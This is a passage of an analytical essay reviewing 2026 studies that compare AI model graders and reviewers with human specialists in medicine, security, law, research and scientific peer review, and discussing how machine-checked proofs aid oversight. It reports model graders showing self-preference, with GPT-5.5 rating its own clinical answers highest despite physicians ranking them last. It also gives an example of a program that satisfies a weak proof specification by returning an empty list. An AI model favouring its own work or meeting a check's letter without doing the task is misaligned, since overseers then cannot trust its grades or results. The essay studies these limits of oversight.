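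Reasons that begin with "never heard of" are hard to transfer to a model. A physicist who has spent years in the field would probably have heard of anyone important, so his ignorance of an author is informative. A model may have read the author's other papers, and those of everyone who agrees with him, so it cannot use its ignorance as a clue in the same way. The physicists also knew that their method could fail, and one of them mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein".

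Physicists ignored Joseph Weber's 1996 paper with Radak because they knew Weber very well, but arXiv's automated filters failed to flag it. *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016) explains that the submissions these filters do flag go to volunteer moderators, who look for familiar names, standard topics and suitable references, and read very few papers in full. One moderator, who was also a journal editor, said he had developed a kind of "neural network" for spotting bad papers. Collins and his co-authors tested only the filters, so their result does not show what a moderator would have done with Weber's paper.

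Outsiders sometimes have to make this judgment with a lot of money at stake. In 1992, Collins reports, Weber wrote to his representatives in Congress, claiming that his own detectors were so sensitive that the far more expensive laser detectors were a waste of money. Physicists could easily dismiss this claim, but a congressman had no obvious way to tell whether the physicists were right.

No one seems to have published a study that asks a current model whether a paper like these is worth a specialist's time. The closest is *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), in which several models were asked to write up a supposed LIGO detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot be that heavy, and none noticed that the signal would be too low in frequency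 for LIGO to identify such a system. These are serious misses, but the models had been asked to write a paper about the discovery, not to review one. The study also does not report how physicists from other fields would have done.

In the main experiment, Collins and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 ten papers from viXra, a server for work outside the scientific mainstream, and told it to treat them as authoritative. Two physicists then scored its answers about the fine structure constant, a basic number in quantum physics, at or near zero out of 10. Without the papers and instructions, GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10, and it correctly dismissed several fringe formulas for the constant as coincidence or speculation. The experiment is a fair warning about how easily someone can corrupt a model, as Collins and colleagues present it, but it does not test domain discrimination, because the model was following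 instructions to trust the papers. If anything, the unaltered model's answers suggest that a model can learn from the written record which ideas physicists reject, at least when the dispute is old.

A proper test would mix new fringe papers with obscure but sound ones, and ask models and physicists which deserve attention. Weber's paper would no longer work, because a model's training data could include what happened to it.

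### The Monty Hall problem after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne expect models to fail on questions that nobody has written about, and tested this with a puzzle. In the original Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant chooses one of three boxes, one containing a car and the other two containing goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining box. The contestant should switch, because the first choice has a one-in-three chance of being right, which leaves a two-in-three chance that the car is in the remaining box.

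Collins and Thorne set the same game among survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025 they put this version to 20 models, and every one advised the contestant to switch. They also put it to people and kept ten replies. All ten respondents considered that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car. A contestant who wants a goat should keep the box they first chose, which has a two-in-three chance of containing one.

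The comparison between people and models was uneven. Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people before asking the new question, which gave them a reason to look for what had changed. The models got no introduction. Collins and Thorne also discarded four of the 14 human replies, two because they gave no explanation and two because the respondents were still disputing the original solution. Even so, all 20 models missed the point, which is unlikely to be an accident. The researchers describe similar failures, such as GPT-4o giving a cat a 50% chance of being alive after the question had stated that it was dead. A grader with this weakness could mistake an unusual experiment for the familiar one it resembles and miss the detail that matters.

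Collins and Thorne conclude from such cases that models improve on a puzzle mainly because people publish the answer or developers correct the models by hand, not because the models reason better. In 2023 the blogger Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall problem were made of glass, and it still advised switching. Later versions got this right, which Collins and Thorne attribute to discussion of Fraser's post. Collins then made up another version, with solid doors and goats that defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They find this result puzzling. It is also evidence against their explanation, because presumably nobody had discussed that version online.

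They predict that models will solve the apocalypse version within a year or two, once their paper has circulated. A model that reasoned better would also solve it, so the prediction is useless as a test. Only new, unpublished variants could show whether a model had learned the answer from the paper or had become better at reasoning.

### Proofs that were in no written record

Open mathematical problems make a better test because they have no published answer for a model to absorb. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a paper that refuted two standard assumptions about how hard certain problems are for computers. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that the time needed grows essentially with the square of the list's length, but the paper lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. An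 internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened.

The improvement is tiny in practice, but it is strong evidence against the claim that models only catch up with what people have written. Many papers had relied on the assumption, so a model that followed the written record would have concluded that it was true. In December 2026, as GeekRadar reported, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, and a check in the proof language Lean confirmed the main result.

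The models combined methods from published mathematics, as mathematicians do. Collins and Thorne could point to this in reply, but they would be giving up the claim that a model needs a published solution. They have a better defence in their own paper, which says that machines can produce new knowledge in fields close to hypernormal science, where researchers agree on the rules. Mathematics fits that description in that mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. This defends their view of how much consensus a machine needs, but not their view that the apparent gains in reasoning are an illusion.

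The proofs have almost no effect on the argument about domain discrimination, because no program can check whether physicists were right to ignore a paper. Generations of mathematicians and computer scientists had also said in print that both problems were worth solving, so the models did not have to make that judgment. A model that can overturn a standard assumption could presumably find a wrong step in most of the proofs a journal receives, but it might still recommend that the editor send Weber's paper out for review.

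## Comparisons of model graders with specialist graders

Researchers can check a prediction against the result of an experiment, but they have no such check on whether a law student's essay deserves a 6 or an 8. To test model graders on such work, they give the same pieces to models and to specialists in the subject, hide who produced each piece, and measure how closely the models and specialists agree.

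The rate at which specialists agree with one another roughly limits how often a model can agree with them, though a model can somewhat exceed that rate. Every specialist has quirks, so a grader that always gave the majority's verdict would match individual specialists more often than they match each other.

### How Kendall's tau compares two rankings

Some studies compare rankings instead of individual verdicts. Kendall's tau, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, does this by taking the ranked items two at a time:

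τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that both graders put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for a complete reversal, and it averages 0 for unrelated rankings.

Suppose specialists rank four systems W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and a model ranks them W, Z, Y, X. Of the six possible pairs, the two rankings agree on the three that include W and disagree on the other three. Kendall's tau is therefore (3 − 3) / 6, or 0, even though the model picked the best system.

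Ranking only four items gives a coarse measure of agreement. Kendall's tau can take only seven values, and swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect score to 0.67 even if the specialists thought the two were almost equally good. Four of the 24 possible orders score 0.67 or higher, so a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of scoring that high.

### Physicians and models grading the same answers

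*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these comparisons, which took place in June 2026. In it, 149 practising American physicians compared answers to 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. One doctor had asked how soon after a birth to recheck the long-term blood sugar of a patient with prediabetes. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

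Each physician received questions from their own specialty and saw two unlabelled answers side by side. They rated which was more accurate, more useful for care, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete, each on a five-point scale with "about equal" in the middle. The physicians made 1,156 such comparisons. Two-thirds of the physicians saw only the text of the answers, and the main results come from them. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each system won minus the percentage it lost.

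| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of verification | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

Feng and colleagues then had the three general-purpose models grade the same pairs, again without labels. Averaged over the five criteria, the rankings from Gemini's grades had a tau of 0.47 with the physicians' rankings. Claude's had 0.27 and GPT-5.5's had −0.20. Combining the three models into a jury gave −0.07, worse than Gemini or Claude alone.

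The five rankings of four systems contain 30 pairs. Gemini put 22 of them in the same order as the physicians did, Claude 19, the jury 14 and GPT-5.5 12.

Feng and colleagues report that the models generally agreed with physicians that OpenEvidence was the best system. But GPT-5.5 and the jury must each have ranked another system first on at least one criterion, because each had a score below 0, which is impossible for a ranking with OpenEvidence at the top. GPT-5.5 rated its own answers especially highly for accuracy and usefulness, although the physicians ranked it last on all five criteria.

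The physicians did not agree closely on individual comparisons. When two of them rated the same pair on the five-point scale, their ratings were within one step of each other about 75% of the time, but a one-step margin is a lenient standard on a scale that short. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria and only 0.09 for ease of verification.

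Averages over hundreds of comparisons can still be stable. Feng and colleagues' results allow a check, because they give separate figures for physicians with and without OpenEvidence accounts. The two groups' rankings agree on 25 of the 30 pairs, an average tau of 0.67. Gemini, with 22 pairs, came fairly close to this level of agreement, and GPT-5.5 was far below it. The comparison is not exact, because the figures for the two groups include physicians who also saw citations, while the models saw only text.

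OpenEvidence's product won the comparison, but the company also supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. The researchers had no ties to the company and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin on most criteria. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians the company emailed completed the survey, and they may not be typical.

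Length may also explain part of the result. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer. In a *Nature Medicine* study published the same month, Vishwanath and colleagues found that general-purpose models beat specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. They used different questions and had 12 physicians at one institution score each answer against a rubric. Since the two panels of physicians reached opposite conclusions about which kind of system is better, a model grader that disagrees with one panel might agree with the other.

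The models also graded under poor conditions. Feng and colleagues set them to do as little reasoning as possible, gave them a one-line explanation of each criterion, and told them to reserve ties for answers that were truly indistinguishable. Physicians comparing the accuracy of OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 called about 40% of the pairs equal. The models' preferences were more extreme, which Feng and colleagues describe as overconfidence, but the instruction about ties may have caused some of the difference.

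### Security reports graded against a checklist

Model graders came much closer to matching a specialist in computer security. For *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set up ten servers, broke into them, and gave AI agents a copy of each disk and alerts from a security product. The agents had to report what the attacker had done and write a plan for repairing the damage. On one server, the attacker had guessed the administrator's password, installed a program that mines cryptocurrency, and left three hidden mechanisms to keep it running.

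Security experts wrote 280 checkpoints for the ten servers, each describing a problem the agent should find. For each checkpoint, a report can earn up to 3 points for finding the problem, giving enough evidence and identifying the cause, and up to 2 points for a correct and complete repair. Three models graded every report, and Wang and colleagues averaged the models' scores.

A security expert then graded ten agents' work on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the models' scores. The correlation between the expert and the models was 0.96, the weighted kappa was 0.94, and the average difference was 0.15 points. These figures compare individual scores, so the 0.96 isn't comparable to Gemini's 0.47 for ranking four clinical systems. High correlations are also easier to reach when a report clearly either mentions the mining program or misses it. The study used only one expert, so it has no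 measure of agreement between experts to compare with these results, although two experts using the same checkpoints would probably agree closely too.

The experts made the difficult judgments when they wrote the checkpoints, deciding which traces of the attack mattered, how much evidence was enough and what counted as a full repair. The models had to check whether a report met these criteria, which is closer to careful reading than to investigating a break-in. An agent that discovered a real problem the experts had overlooked would have received no credit for it.

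### German case solutions and the spread between examiners

Detailed criteria do not always make specialists agree. German law students answer exam cases in a fixed form, stating the rule, defining its terms, applying it to the facts and drawing a conclusion. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had legal graders mark 45 such solutions on ten criteria worth 100 points in all. People had written 15 of the solutions alone and 15 with AI help, and models had written the other 15. Three graders marked each solution without knowing who or what had produced it. The highest and lowest of the three marks differed by 23.9 points on average.

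GPT-5.4-mini, a small and cheap model, marked the same solutions using the same criteria and a reference solution. Its marks had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human mark and typically differed from it by 10.8 points. Agreement on whether a solution should pass had a kappa of 0.60. If the human marks are normally distributed, a gap of 23.9 points among three graders means that each grader is typically about 14 points from the average of the other two. By this estimate, the model was no further from the consensus than a person would be.

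Nagl and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether a model could replace a grader. For each human grader, they checked whether the model's marks were closer to the other graders' marks than that person's were, with a small allowance in the model's favour. A model passed if this was true for at least half of the graders. On solutions written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each passed with three of the five graders, while four other models failed.

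On solutions written by models, GPT-5.4-mini beat none of the graders, and the other five models also did worse than before. Five graders are too few for firm conclusions, since the confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's share of wins runs from 0.15 to 0.95. But its correlation with the human marks also fell, from 0.76 to 0.64. A model overseeing AI systems will mostly read their work, so its results on human essays may make it look more reliable than it is.

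The model and the human graders disagreed more when a solution took a different approach from the reference solution. This is a serious weakness in a grader of new work, where no reference solution exists and an unexpected approach may be the most valuable part.

### A strict examiner in Thailand

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of a missing criterion. Three certified examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 essays from a mock bar examination, five on each of three questions. All had the official marking regulation and an official answer. The regulation combines whether the final answer is correct with how good the reasoning is, rated from unusable to very good.

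The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which extends the idea behind kappa to several graders and to numerical scores. On two of the questions, alpha was 0.75 both among the examiners and among three leading models. On the other question, the models still agreed with one another (0.68), but the examiners' alpha fell to −0.34, which means they agreed less than they would by chance.

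Most of the disagreement came from three essays on whether a company was bound by its director's actions. The students reached the correct conclusion but did not cite Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decided the case. The marking regulation does not specify how to grade a correct answer that omits the decisive rule. One examiner called the reasoning unusable and gave the essays 1, 1 and 2 out of 10. The other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

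None of the 26 models consistently marked like the strict examiner. On average, 22 scored the three essays at or near the level of the other two examiners, and three scored between those two and the strict examiner. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.3. The three leading models mentioned the missing section every time they explained their marks, but they penalised it less than the strict examiner did.

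This evidence is limited because it comes from three essays and one dissenting examiner, and with two other strict examiners the strict reading might have been the majority one. But the three examiners agreed well on the other twelve essays, so the strict examiner was not simply harsh. The strict reading is also easy to defend, because a student who gets the right answer without the rule that makes it right may have been lucky. A developer who chose whichever model agreed best with the average examiner would never choose one that marked this way. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that a panel of models can therefore agree closely and still leave out a legitimate expert view.

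Eight of the models had also taken the exam, and the examiners did not know that any candidate was an AI. Grok 4.1 Fast had the lowest score of the eight, 8 out of 30, but the marks it gave as a grader matched the majority of examiners more closely than those of any other model in the group. With only eight models, this pattern could be chance. It is also what one would expect when a grader has the official answer, because comparing an essay with an answer takes less legal skill than writing an answer.

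Results were much worse in a study of European human rights cases, where no official answer existed. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked a legal expert and three models whether selected passages supported a court's decision and were enough to reach it. Agreement between the expert and the models ranged from a kappa of −0.23 to 0.40. The models dated from 2024 and the study covered only 30 sets of passages, so it is weak evidence about current graders.

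### When experts barely agree about research

Specialists agreed least about which of two pieces of research was better. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a system that proposes research ideas, then had AI agents carry out some of the ideas and write reports. They wanted to use GPT-5.5 to compare the reports, so they first checked its choices against people's. They recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person judged one pair of reports, and each of the ten pairs had five judges.

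GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. Random choices would have agreed 50% of the time. The model agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

The low agreement between experts limits how well any grader could do. Suppose each expert has a probability p of choosing whichever report most experts would prefer. Two experts then agree with probability

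p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 0.58 when p is 0.7. A grader that always chose the preferred report would therefore match individual experts 70% of the time, and in the long run no grader could do better. At 68%, GPT-5.5 was about as close to these experts as it is possible to get.

The sample is small, and the confidence interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so GPT-5.5 may be no better at predicting an expert's choice than another expert is. The participants knew the general field but may have had no experience with the specific topics. Specialists in those topics might have agreed more with one another and less with the model. The result does show that, on open-ended work where experts often disagree, a model grader can agree with an expert as often as another expert does.

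### Models that prefer their own work

Self-preference is a model grader's tendency to rate its own or similar output too highly. The output may deserve a high mark, so researchers need an outside standard, such as the physicians' ranking in the clinical study, to show self-preference.

GPT-5.5 was not told which answers were its own, so its preference for them must have come from something in the text. It may have favoured a familiar style. It may also have judged the answers by the same beliefs that had produced them, as Collins did when he marked his own. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by having another model reword every answer. If GPT-5.5 still preferred its own, the cause would be the content.

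Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found the same tendency in models doing its staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the institute gave models tasks that its employees regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it sets for people. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

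*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models, none of which met the standard for employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with this preference has little reason to revise a weak draft, and it would often choose its own draft over a colleague's better one.

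Epoch graded this work by hand and found a large difference between two models that are roughly tied at the top of its index of benchmark results. On the real tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Benchmarks mostly use tasks that are easy to score, whereas this work was open-ended. Epoch set the standard itself, however, so another institute might have marked the same work differently.

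Self-preference seems to have been weak in the security study. None of the three models scored systems from its own developer noticeably higher, and they differed mainly in how strict they were. A grader has much less room for favouritism when checking whether a report identified a particular malicious file than when answering "Which response is more factually accurate?"

### Whether written criteria explain the agreement

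Together, these studies suggest that model graders agree with specialists when someone has written down the criteria, and agree less when the criteria are left to judgment.

| Work | What graders had to go on | Models and specialists | Specialists among themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security reports | Checkpoints for each server | Correlation of 0.96 | Not measured |
| German legal cases | Ten criteria; models also had a reference solution | Correlation of 0.76 | Average gap of 23.9 points |
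| Thai essays with a missing citation | Regulation that does not cover the omission | 22 of 26 models near the majority | Split two to one |
| Research reports | General criteria | Same choice 68% of the time | Same choice 58% of the time |
| Clinical answers | One line for each criterion | Tau from −0.20 to 0.47 | Tau of 0.67 between two groups |

The rows of the table differ in subject, models and measure of agreement, so their order is weak evidence. Differences within a single study are more informative. In the Thai examination, the graders and the regulation stayed the same, but agreement among the examiners broke down on the one point that the regulation did not cover, while most of the models still agreed with one another. Experts also disagreed with one another about the research reports. Vague criteria therefore often lower a model's agreement with specialists by making the specialists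 disagree among themselves, which limits how closely any model can match them. In those cases, low agreement may not reflect a fault in the model.

The clinical study is harder to explain this way. Physicians with and without OpenEvidence accounts produced similar overall rankings from only one-line criteria. They apparently shared a sense of what makes a clinical answer good that GPT-5.5 did not have. This looks like the collective tacit knowledge that Collins thinks models lack. A simpler explanation is that physicians preferred longer answers, while GPT-5.5 ranked its own short ones higher. Gemini also came within three pairs of the agreement between the two groups of physicians, so another language-trained model had learned most of whatever GPT-5.5 was missing.

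The German results suggest that a written criterion is not enough for a model to agree closely with the graders. All ten criteria were in writing, but the model agreed with the graders most on whether a solution reached the right result and found the right legal issues, and least on terminology and formal correctness. A reference solution shows which issues a student should have found, but not how many marks to take off for clumsy wording, which depends on the field's norms.

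Specialists could try to write all their grading criteria into a rubric, as the security experts did. Feng and colleagues decided against a rubric for their physicians, citing evidence that in expert fields rubrics are less accurate than comparing two answers side by side. Whoever writes a rubric has to decide in advance what makes an answer good. Graders using a rubric can also agree only because it leaves out whatever they would have argued about. If the Thai regulation had set a mark for essays without the decisive citation, all three examiners would have given that mark, and at least one would still have thought it wrong.

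Written criteria help an overseer most when specialists can foresee what might go wrong. Someone who has investigated many computer break-ins can list the places where an attacker might hide a program. Nobody can make such a list for a kind of work that no specialist has done, which is where people would most like to rely on a model grader.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics is the extreme case of grading by written criteria. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Once Lean had confirmed the main result in the disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, mathematicians did not have to search that argument for a false step or decide whether to trust the OpenAI model that had produced it. Confident writing does not affect Lean's result, and neither does a bias toward its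 own work, since it has none. A grader who reads an ordinary written proof has to find the error unaided, and may miss it because the surrounding argument is fluent.

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether the statement is the right one. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of customers, with a proof that it works. The formal statement requires only that the output be in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so Lean would accept the proof. The company should also have required the output to contain the same names as the input.

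An experienced programmer would probably remember that requirement, but large programs have thousands of them, and many are easy to leave out. Ordinary software tests also miss whatever nobody thought to test. A proof that a program meets its specification therefore moves much of the overseer's work from reading the code to reading the specification, which means much less reading when the specification is one page and the code is ten thousand.

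In pure mathematics the gap is smaller, because mathematicians have often agreed on a precise statement of a famous problem long before anyone solves it. They still have to judge whether a new theorem is interesting and whether its method will help with other problems. Proof assistants can't assess either, and a model grader asked to do so would be answering the kind of question on which Artiles's experts barely agreed.

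Outside mathematics and software, checks of this kind cover only part of the work. Someone could run an agent's repair plan on a copy of the compromised server and see whether the mining program came back. That would be better evidence than any grader's opinion of the plan, but it would miss anything else the attacker had left behind that stayed inactive during the test. For the doctor who asked when to recheck a patient's blood sugar after a birth, a program could confirm that an answer quotes the current guideline correctly, but not that the guideline suits her patient.

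## Specialists' ratings of AI and human reviews of scientific papers

Peer reviewers have to find a paper's faults themselves and decide how much each one matters. Most tests of AI reviewers compare only their scores or verdicts with people's, but Kim and colleagues divided each review into single criticisms and asked scientists from the paper's subfield to judge every one. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in the physical, biological and health sciences, most of them published in *Nature Communications*.

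### Three ratings in sequence

The scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct, and were told to reject it if they had even slight doubts about its main point. If they accepted it, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. To meet all three standards, a criticism had to be correct, have the highest level of significance and come with enough evidence.

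The human criticisms came from the journals' published reports, with up to three reviewers for each paper. The AI reviewers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, read each manuscript as it stood before peer review. Kim and colleagues blocked the models from the websites that host the final papers and the reviews. But the papers came out between 2020 and 2025, so the models may have read some of them in training.

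Each scientist also chose the best and the worst human review of the paper. The best one is a demanding baseline, since an editor who invites three reviewers cannot know in advance which will do best. The scientists knew which reviews an AI had written, which could have made them harsher or more forgiving.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance of correct criticisms (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Met all three standards |
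|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but more of its criticisms met all three standards (p = 0.009). The other two models were about level with the best human on that combined measure. GPT-5.2 led because the scientists put 68% of its correct criticisms in the top category for significance, compared with 53% of the best human reviewers'. Evidence had little to do with the lead, since only one of the 260 ratings that put a GPT-5.2 criticism in that category was followed by a failure on the evidence standard.

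The instructions probably explain part of this. Kim and colleagues told the models to raise at most five criticisms and to include only major issues. The human reviewers had no limit, and one made 72 points. The cap should raise a model's percentage, because a person who makes four important points and then lists five typos gets a low percentage, although Kim and colleagues call the cap a stricter bar for the models. In total, the best human reviewers received 544 ratings that met all three standards and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author who wanted to know everything that was wrong with a paper would have learned more from the human reviewer.

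The scientists' overall verdicts were also less favourable to the models than the percentages. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review in 49% of cases, and the other two models' reviews in about 30%.

### Accurate criticisms that a field considers misplaced

The scientists left 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews. The most common complaint, made in 54 comments, was that the AI did not know the norms of the field. In another 46, the scientists called a criticism too harsh or beyond the scope of the paper. In both groups, the AI had usually described the paper accurately but misjudged how much the problem mattered.

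In one example, GPT-5.2 reviewed a paper from LHCb, a particle-physics experiment at CERN. The physicists had fitted a curve to their data to measure how often certain particles appeared. They took most of the curve's shape from a simulation and held it fixed, but did not publish the values they used. GPT-5.2 objected that nobody outside the experiment could reproduce the measurement without those values, and suggested publishing them with a short description of the fit.

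The specialist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant to this paper. CERN keeps these details internal, and other physicists do not expect the authors to release them except in special cases, such as when theorists need the data.

This is close to what Collins's account of collective tacit knowledge predicts. GPT-5.2's reviews reflected the general rule that others should be able to reproduce a published result, but not how far this community lets its members depart from it. Collins describes the same limitation in a baking machine.

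However, the specialist explained the norm in a few sentences, so it was at most relational tacit knowledge, and a developer could add it to the model's instructions. The existing instructions may have caused the mistake, because Kim and colleagues had given the models *Nature*'s reviewing criteria, one of which is whether a paper reports its methods in enough detail for others to reproduce the results. Collins could reply that it is easy to write down one norm after someone has broken it, and that the hard part is knowing thousands of them and when each applies. The CERN case cannot settle this. A better test would be to give a model a few hundred papers from the same experiment, from which it could work out what the physicists normally leave out, and see whether it still made the objection.

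In another example, the AI's criticism probably did not come from ignorance. Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed a study that projected how more intensive farming would affect wildlife around the world, with species losses of up to 89%. Claude objected that the factors in the study's models explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in the data. The specialist answered, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!", and called 36% impressive. But Claude had written in the same criticism that low figures are common in studies using this database. It had evidently learned the norm and still thought that such weak models could not support a global projection. The specialist defended the 36% but did not address the 5% or the projection.

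A field's norms can also be bad, and a reviewer who objects to them may be helping the field. The ratings can't reveal such cases because the specialist's view is taken as correct. The ratings also often come from a single specialist. Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time, so a second physicist or ecologist might have defended some of the objections that the first dismissed.

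### Text that the AI reviewers overlooked

Other failures have little to do with belonging to a community. In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that the AI reviewer had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, although the paper describes the correction over eight lines and gives its equation. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote that a paper on a new MRI scanner did not describe its imaging methods. The paper did describe them, but not under a separate heading.

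Kim and colleagues attribute these mistakes to limited memory. When an AI reviewer has opened many files, the software summarises the earlier material to make room, and details are lost. This is plausible for long papers with a lot of code, but they did not test it, and it does not explain why a missing heading would matter. Either way, the remedy is more careful reading, because a model does not need years of experience in atmospheric science to find an equation in the material it was given.

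Some of the models' apparent errors came from the test itself. Nine comments concerned criticisms that relied on work published after the manuscript. In one case, the specialist thought Claude's claims were fine but marked them incorrect because the supporting study was published two years after the manuscript. This could not happen with a new manuscript, so the models' correctness scores are slightly too low in this respect.

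Kim and colleagues say that human reviewers do not share these weaknesses, but they sorted only the comments about AI reviews. Human reviewers also miss things that are in a paper, and the study does not show how often.

### Code, statistics and the exact meaning of words

The scientists also left 132 comments praising the AI reviews. The largest group (45) was about statistics and methods, and another 28 were about reading source code. In the most serious case, a paper reported that a wireless health-monitoring patch took up to 800 readings a second. Gemini 3.0 Pro opened the program that ran the patch and found a half-second pause after each reading, which limited the patch to about two readings a second. The specialist said that a human reviewer would not have looked at the code, and that if the code was right, the paper's core data were wrong.

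In a further 27 comments, scientists credited the models with technical knowledge of the subfield. One chemistry paper described changes to some drug molecules as "stereo-controlled", meaning that the reaction favours one spatial arrangement of the atoms over its mirror image or other variants. GPT-5.2 pointed out that the paper did not report how much of each arrangement the reaction produced. None of the human reviewers had mentioned this omission, which the specialist considered important.

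GPT-5.2 read the word "universal" just as strictly in a paper on how bacterial communities resist invaders, objecting that the authors had not shown their result to hold beyond the bacteria they studied. This time the specialist called the criticism harsh but correct, and added that people who model bacteria would not read the paper as claiming a universal law. Both criticisms rely on the literal meaning of a word. Chemists want "stereo-controlled" to be read that way, but these biologists apparently use "universal" more loosely. A reviewer who always read strictly would therefore seem expert to the chemists but pedantic to the biologists, so the 27 comments are good evidence that the models know technical vocabulary but weaker evidence that they know how each community uses it.

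### How much the reviews overlap

Replacing human reviewers with AI could narrow the range of criticisms an author receives. To measure this, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of criticisms of the same paper and decide whether both made the same complaint about the same thing. It agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 93% of 164 pairs. Criticisms from two different AI reviewers were the same in about 21% of pairs, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers.

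This comparison exaggerates the difference because the AI reviews were shorter, averaging about four points, while the human reviews averaged about nine. If two reviews make the same four points, 4 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 25%. If two reviews make the same nine points, 9 of 81 pairs match, or 11%. Relative to these maximums, two AI reviewers came close to complete agreement, while two human reviewers reached between a quarter and a third of it. The difference is therefore roughly threefold, which is still large.

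An AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as the 26% that a second human raised. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in any human review. The scientists rated 82% of those as correct and 48% as meeting all three standards.

Kim and colleagues also worked out what different panels of reviewers would have produced for 53 of the papers. Three humans made an average of 3.9 criticisms per paper that met all three standards and that nobody else on the panel had made. Replacing one human with an AI left the figure at 3.9, replacing two lowered it to 3.5, and replacing all three lowered it to 1.8. The three AIs also made about half as many criticisms in total (12.7 against 25.8), so the share that was useful and distinct was nearly the same, at 14% for the AIs and 15% for the humans. The cap of five points per review may explain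 much of the drop. Without it, the models might have found more new problems, or repeated one another even more.

### Models that grade the criticisms

If a model could rate criticisms in the scientists' place, researchers could test each new AI reviewer without another 469 hours of specialists' time. Kim and colleagues tested this on 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated separately. The table shows how often two raters agreed. The rows for single models compare each model with the first scientist.

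| Raters | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scientists | 85.8% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and a scientist | 87.9% | 56.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 and a scientist | 82.0% | 56.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and a scientist | 81.5% | 54.0% | 87.4% |
| Two of these models | 89–92% | 85–89% | 91–93% |

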